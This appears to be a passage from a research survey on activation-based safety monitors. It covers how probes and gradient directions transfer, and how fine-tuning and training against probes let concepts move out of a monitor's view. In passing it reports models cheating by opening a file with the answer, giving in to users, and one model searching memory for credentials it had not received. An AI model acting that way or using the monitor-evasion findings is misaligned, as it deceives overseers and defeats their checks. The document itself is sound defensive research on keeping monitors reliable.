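The main test of transfer for detector gradients is by Beaglehole and colleagues, who took directions from question-answering data and used them to detect hallucinations in general queries. Recursive feature machines had a clear lead with a single layer and almost none after combining layers. Some of the single-layer lead seems to have come from thresholds, judging by the F1 scores. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 71.0% but an F1 score of only 0.244, and another method that flagged almost nothing still had an accuracy of 67.3%. The logistic detector was therefore probably missing most hallucinations, and a better threshold might have helped it. Without AUROC values, we can't tell how much worse its direction was than the one from recursive feature machines.

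Donnelly and colleagues provide the closest thing to a matched comparison for the Jacobian lens. They tried to predict the marker from activations just before the model began its reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of the best of 10 probes and of the best of 22 lens readouts.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 |
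| EvalAwareBench, tests of evaluation awareness | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers, another such set | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 |

The lens did slightly better, but this is weak evidence that it transfers better, because the researchers picked the best performers using the test results and the lens had more than twice as many attempts. The choice of words also mattered a lot, and the readout taken from Anthropic's work had a median of only 0.531. The BBH results provide little evidence, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973.

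The same study shows that a direction with a causal effect can be a poor detector. One mean-difference direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, no better than chance, but adding it to the activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with a marker from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%.

No published test seems to fit probes and model-gradient directions on the same safety data and then compare them on entirely new datasets. Detecting sabotage by AI agents would be a good setting for such a test, because strong probes for it already exist. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on false statements and tested them on agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks with opportunities for hidden sabotage. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than did a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

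In a matched experiment, researchers would use one model and one set of training prompts to compute a mean difference, a tuned logistic probe, an AGOP direction, an average model gradient and a direction optimised by intervention. They would also train a small classifier on the Jacobian lens's word scores, using the same labels as the probes. For every method, they would try the same number of settings, combine tokens in the same way, and set the threshold on the same harmless traffic. They would fix all of this before opening the test datasets, which should include the long prompts, multi-turn conversations and adaptive attacks that Kramár and colleagues found difficult.

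The test data should also distinguish recognizing the truth from acting on it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) has a suitable design. It gives a model the same record under honest and deceptive instructions, asks the model whether a customer is entitled to something, and applies the Jacobian lens at the end of the question and at the first word of the answer. Such cases could show whether a monitor misses deception because the model never represented the truth or because the chosen output did not depend on it.

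If directions that the model uses transfer better, their advantage over probes should grow as the test data become less like the training data. If the advantage appears only when the model acts on what it recognises, the gradient-derived directions are predicting behaviour, and a monitor would still need a probe to detect what the model recognises but does not act on.

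## What further training does to a direction

A direction can also fail when the inputs stay the same and the model changes. Developers fine-tune models for new tasks, retrain them to correct bad behaviour and compress them to save memory. All of these alter the model's weights, but the monitor still uses a direction computed with the old ones.

### How a direction goes stale

Suppose a monitor reads gender from the toy résumé screener's activation $(g, q)$ by projecting it onto the direction (1, 0). Further training could move gender to a new third coordinate and leave the first at zero. The monitor would then always read zero, although a new linear probe could easily find gender. Training could also remove gender from the activation altogether, in which case no detector at that layer could recover it.

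A concept can also persist in a form that no linear detector can detect. For example, suppose $g$ is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the activation contains two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is +1 or −1 at random and $b = ag$. Each coordinate averages zero in both groups, so the mean difference is zero. Every linear score also has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product $ab = a^2 g = g$ recovers gender, and a nonlinear detector or the model's later layers could compute it.

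### Ordinary updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often probes lose accuracy when a model is updated without being trained to defeat them. Duan fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them again after up to twelve kinds of update. This gave 2,520 comparisons, one for each combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

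Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, did almost no harm. It lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons and never pushed it below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA caused a drop of that size in 43% of comparisons, or 54% when the model was also quantized, and left 13.75% of the probes below 0.70. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with drops of that size in 57% of comparisons across all updates, against 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for prompts that call for a refusal. Some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handle personal data, which may partly explain this. The 2,520 comparisons also share two models and four datasets, so these percentages are less certain than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

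A probe can lose more in practice than a small fall in AUROC suggests. The high-stakes probe's median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the median share of cases it caught fell by 11.7 percentage points.

In most cases, the model probably still represented the concept, but along a different direction. Duan trained new probes for 42 of the combinations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

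### Penalising the gradient along a direction

Developers can also use a concept direction in the training objective, in which case training acts on the same internal state that the monitor reads. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, study two kinds of rule that such training can impose. A rule about reliance forbids the model from basing some output on a concept but allows it to represent the concept. A rule about expression limits how much of the concept appears in the model's outputs or activations. The two can conflict. A model must rely on recognising harm to refuse harmful requests, so a rule against relying on harmfulness would be a mistake.

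To reduce reliance, they add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In its simplest form it is the squared slope of the model's output $s$ along the concept direction $v$, averaged over examples:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)^2\big].$$

In the toy screener with $s = 3q + gq$, the slope along gender is $q$, so an applicant with $q = 2$ adds $4\lambda$ to the loss. Training can reduce this contribution to zero by changing the scoring rule to $s = 3q$. The activation stays the same, so any monitor that reads $g$ from it is unaffected.

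Their main test was the waterbird task, with 2,066 training birds. The background always matched the bird in training, so a network could fit the labels using either one. To find the background direction, they placed 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference between the two activations. They recomputed this direction every 100 training steps. The test set showed each bird on both backgrounds, and they recorded accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. When they trained the whole network, this accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and 93% to 97.7% with the penalties.

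At the network's last layer, three penalties left the original direction working as a monitor, with an AUROC near 1: the plain gradient, the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the activation, and the change in output after a random shift along the direction. The most accurate penalties pushed its AUROC towards chance. One explanation is that some penalties, such as gradient times input, multiply the slope by the amount of the concept in the activation. Training can reduce that product by shrinking the amount, which erases the concept. Fel and colleagues found that the background stayed readable if they blocked the gradient through that amount. When they applied the penalties at an earlier layer, the original direction's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above for every penalty, but the worst-group accuracies were lower, at 85.9% to 93.8%.

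### Why the concept moves

Recomputing the direction every 100 steps was important because, when the researchers kept penalising the initial direction, the network began to represent the background along another direction, where the penalty had no effect.

They explain this with a two-layer linear model. Let $W_u$ be the weights through which an unwanted feature $x_u$ enters the hidden layer, let $w$ be the weights that read the hidden layer, and let $P$ remove the old concept direction between the two. Gradient descent then changes $W_u$ at the rate

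$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u],$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction error. $W_u$ does not appear on the right, so a new encoding can start to grow even if the removal left no trace of the old one. For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1 and a squared-error loss, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_u]$ just after a clean removal is $-\beta_u$, where $\beta_u$ is the weight that the best linear predictor gives the feature. The more useful the concept is for the task, the faster it comes back. It comes back along $Pw$, a direction that the next layer already reads.

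Recomputing the direction often enough keeps the penalty on the concept, but the concept can survive in a form that linear probes miss. In a small simulated network where a freshly estimated direction was removed at short intervals, linear probes eventually found almost no trace of the concept, but a nonlinear probe still read it nearly perfectly and the network still used it. Something similar happened in the waterbird network with LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could read. At the layer where the researchers applied it, a new linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the concept again.

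### Five levels of monitoring

A concept can therefore be "still monitorable" in several senses. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels, based on how much of the original monitor needs replacing.

| Level | Detector | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction | A concept still readable along that direction |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
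| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept that no linear probe reads there |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | A concept that is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Evidence in the text |

Success at level 5 does not show that the trained model itself still represents the concept.

Three language-model experiments tested the first two levels. In the first, preference training made OLMo-3-7B more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected, although a language-model judge found fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic. A reliance penalty prevented most of this increase and kept the other benefits of the training. In the second, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened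 the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, while training with a probe's score nearly eliminated this behavior. The third experiment trained two models, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without refusals, to stop giving harmful answers.

| Behaviour | How training used the direction | Original detector, before | Original detector, after | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user | Reliance penalty | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
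| Opening the file | Gradient through the probe's score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file | Score as part of the reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | Gradient through the probe's score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The figures are AUROC, except in the file experiment, where they are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples). A new linear probe restored detection in all three experiments. However, the trained models only read the test texts, which came from the untrained models, public datasets or templates. The results show that the trained models still represent familiar examples of the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch any misconduct the trained models might still produce themselves.

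The original detector did much worse when gradients passed through its score, because training can then lower the score by changing the activations that a given text produces. If the score only enters the reward, training mainly lowers it by making different text more likely. The harmfulness probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 when it was used only as a reward. Moving the original detector to a different layer would not have solved the problem. Training acted on layer 19, but the gradient also passed through earlier layers, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards.

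### Training against probes

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from a similar method. They trained models to lower a probe's score on the models' own responses, and compared fixed probes with probes that they updated after every training step. With fixed probes, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, and their average score stayed above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, training against updated probes raised the model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

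Linear probes that Libon and colleagues trained from scratch afterwards had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the untrained models. The researchers see this as evidence against the view that developers should never train against interpretability tools.

The row on harmful answers in the table above comes from Fel and colleagues' rerun of the harmlessness method. Both studies found that developers can build a new linear probe that works, but only one also tested whether the deployed probe still works. The deployed probe's AUROC fell by a similar amount whether the training probe was fixed or updated. After 400 updates on Mistral it was 0.30, so the probe tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones.

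Training can improve probe scores without producing good answers. In the harmlessness experiments by Libon and colleagues, many responses at the selected checkpoints were disrupted text, and at most 1% were explicit refusals. Responses in the honesty experiment stayed coherent. Fel and colleagues reduced harmfulness by taking the reward from a frozen copy of the model, but the trained models refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralising monologues or repeated refusal phrases. These harmlessness comparisons used one random seed per setting, and nobody has shown that the results hold for the largest models.

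### When the later layers change

Training can leave a concept's representation intact and still change what the model does with it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that the effect of a given sparse autoencoder feature on the model's behaviour often changed during post-training. Anthropic also found it hard to identify a clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity changed during post-training. The card doesn't say how many features changed in effect, so it is unclear how common this is.

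A probe can still work after such a change, because it depends only on the activations it reads. A model gradient also depends on every layer above. In the toy screener, the reliance penalty therefore preserves a gender probe but makes a stored hiring gradient out of date. Jacobian lens matrices can also go out of date this way, because they summarise all the later layers. Directions from recursive feature machines go out of date under the same conditions as probes, because they come from a detector that reads the activations.

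A feature's effect can depend on its strength even when the later layers don't change. In one transcript, an earlier version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not received. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse more often, and weakening it led the model to use ordinary methods, so both changes reduced the searching. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct but greater strengthening reduced it. If training changes how active such a feature usually is, the gradient along it could change sign.

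### Keeping directions up to date

Developers should retest every monitor on a fixed set of labelled examples after any fine-tuning, though a spot check is probably enough after quantization alone. The retest should use the deployed threshold and record missed cases and false alarms, since AUROC can be high even when either is common. Tracking the monitor's alarm rate in ordinary use is a poor substitute, because an outdated probe may stop raising alarms.

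The angle between the old and new directions is also an unreliable sign that the old direction no longer separates the groups. If the mean difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4), it turns by 50°, but the group means still differ by 2 along the old direction. Fel and colleagues observed a rotation of about this size in Mistral, while the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84.

If further training has made a probe less accurate, developers can first try a repair that needs no labels. They run the same prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation to the corresponding old one. The old probe then scores $w^\top A h_{\text{new}}$, so the new direction is $A^\top w$. Duan tested this on 216 combinations, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for personal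 data returned almost exactly to their original level. The method requires the old model or its stored activations, and it cannot recover a concept that training has erased.

If realignment fails, the next step is to fit a new probe on labelled activations from the new model and choose a new threshold. Comparing this probe with a nonlinear one can show whether the concept has become harder for a linear probe to detect. If developers used the original probe in training, they should take all these steps even when its scores look good, and evaluate the model's behaviour separately.

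After further training, developers need to recompute gradient-derived directions and lens matrices from the updated model. A labelled detection test may not show that the old ones are out of date, because a probe on the same layer can still read the concept after its effect has changed. Developers can instead record how adding or removing a direction affects the model on a few prompts, then repeat those interventions after each training run. If the effects have changed, the old gradient no longer describes the model.
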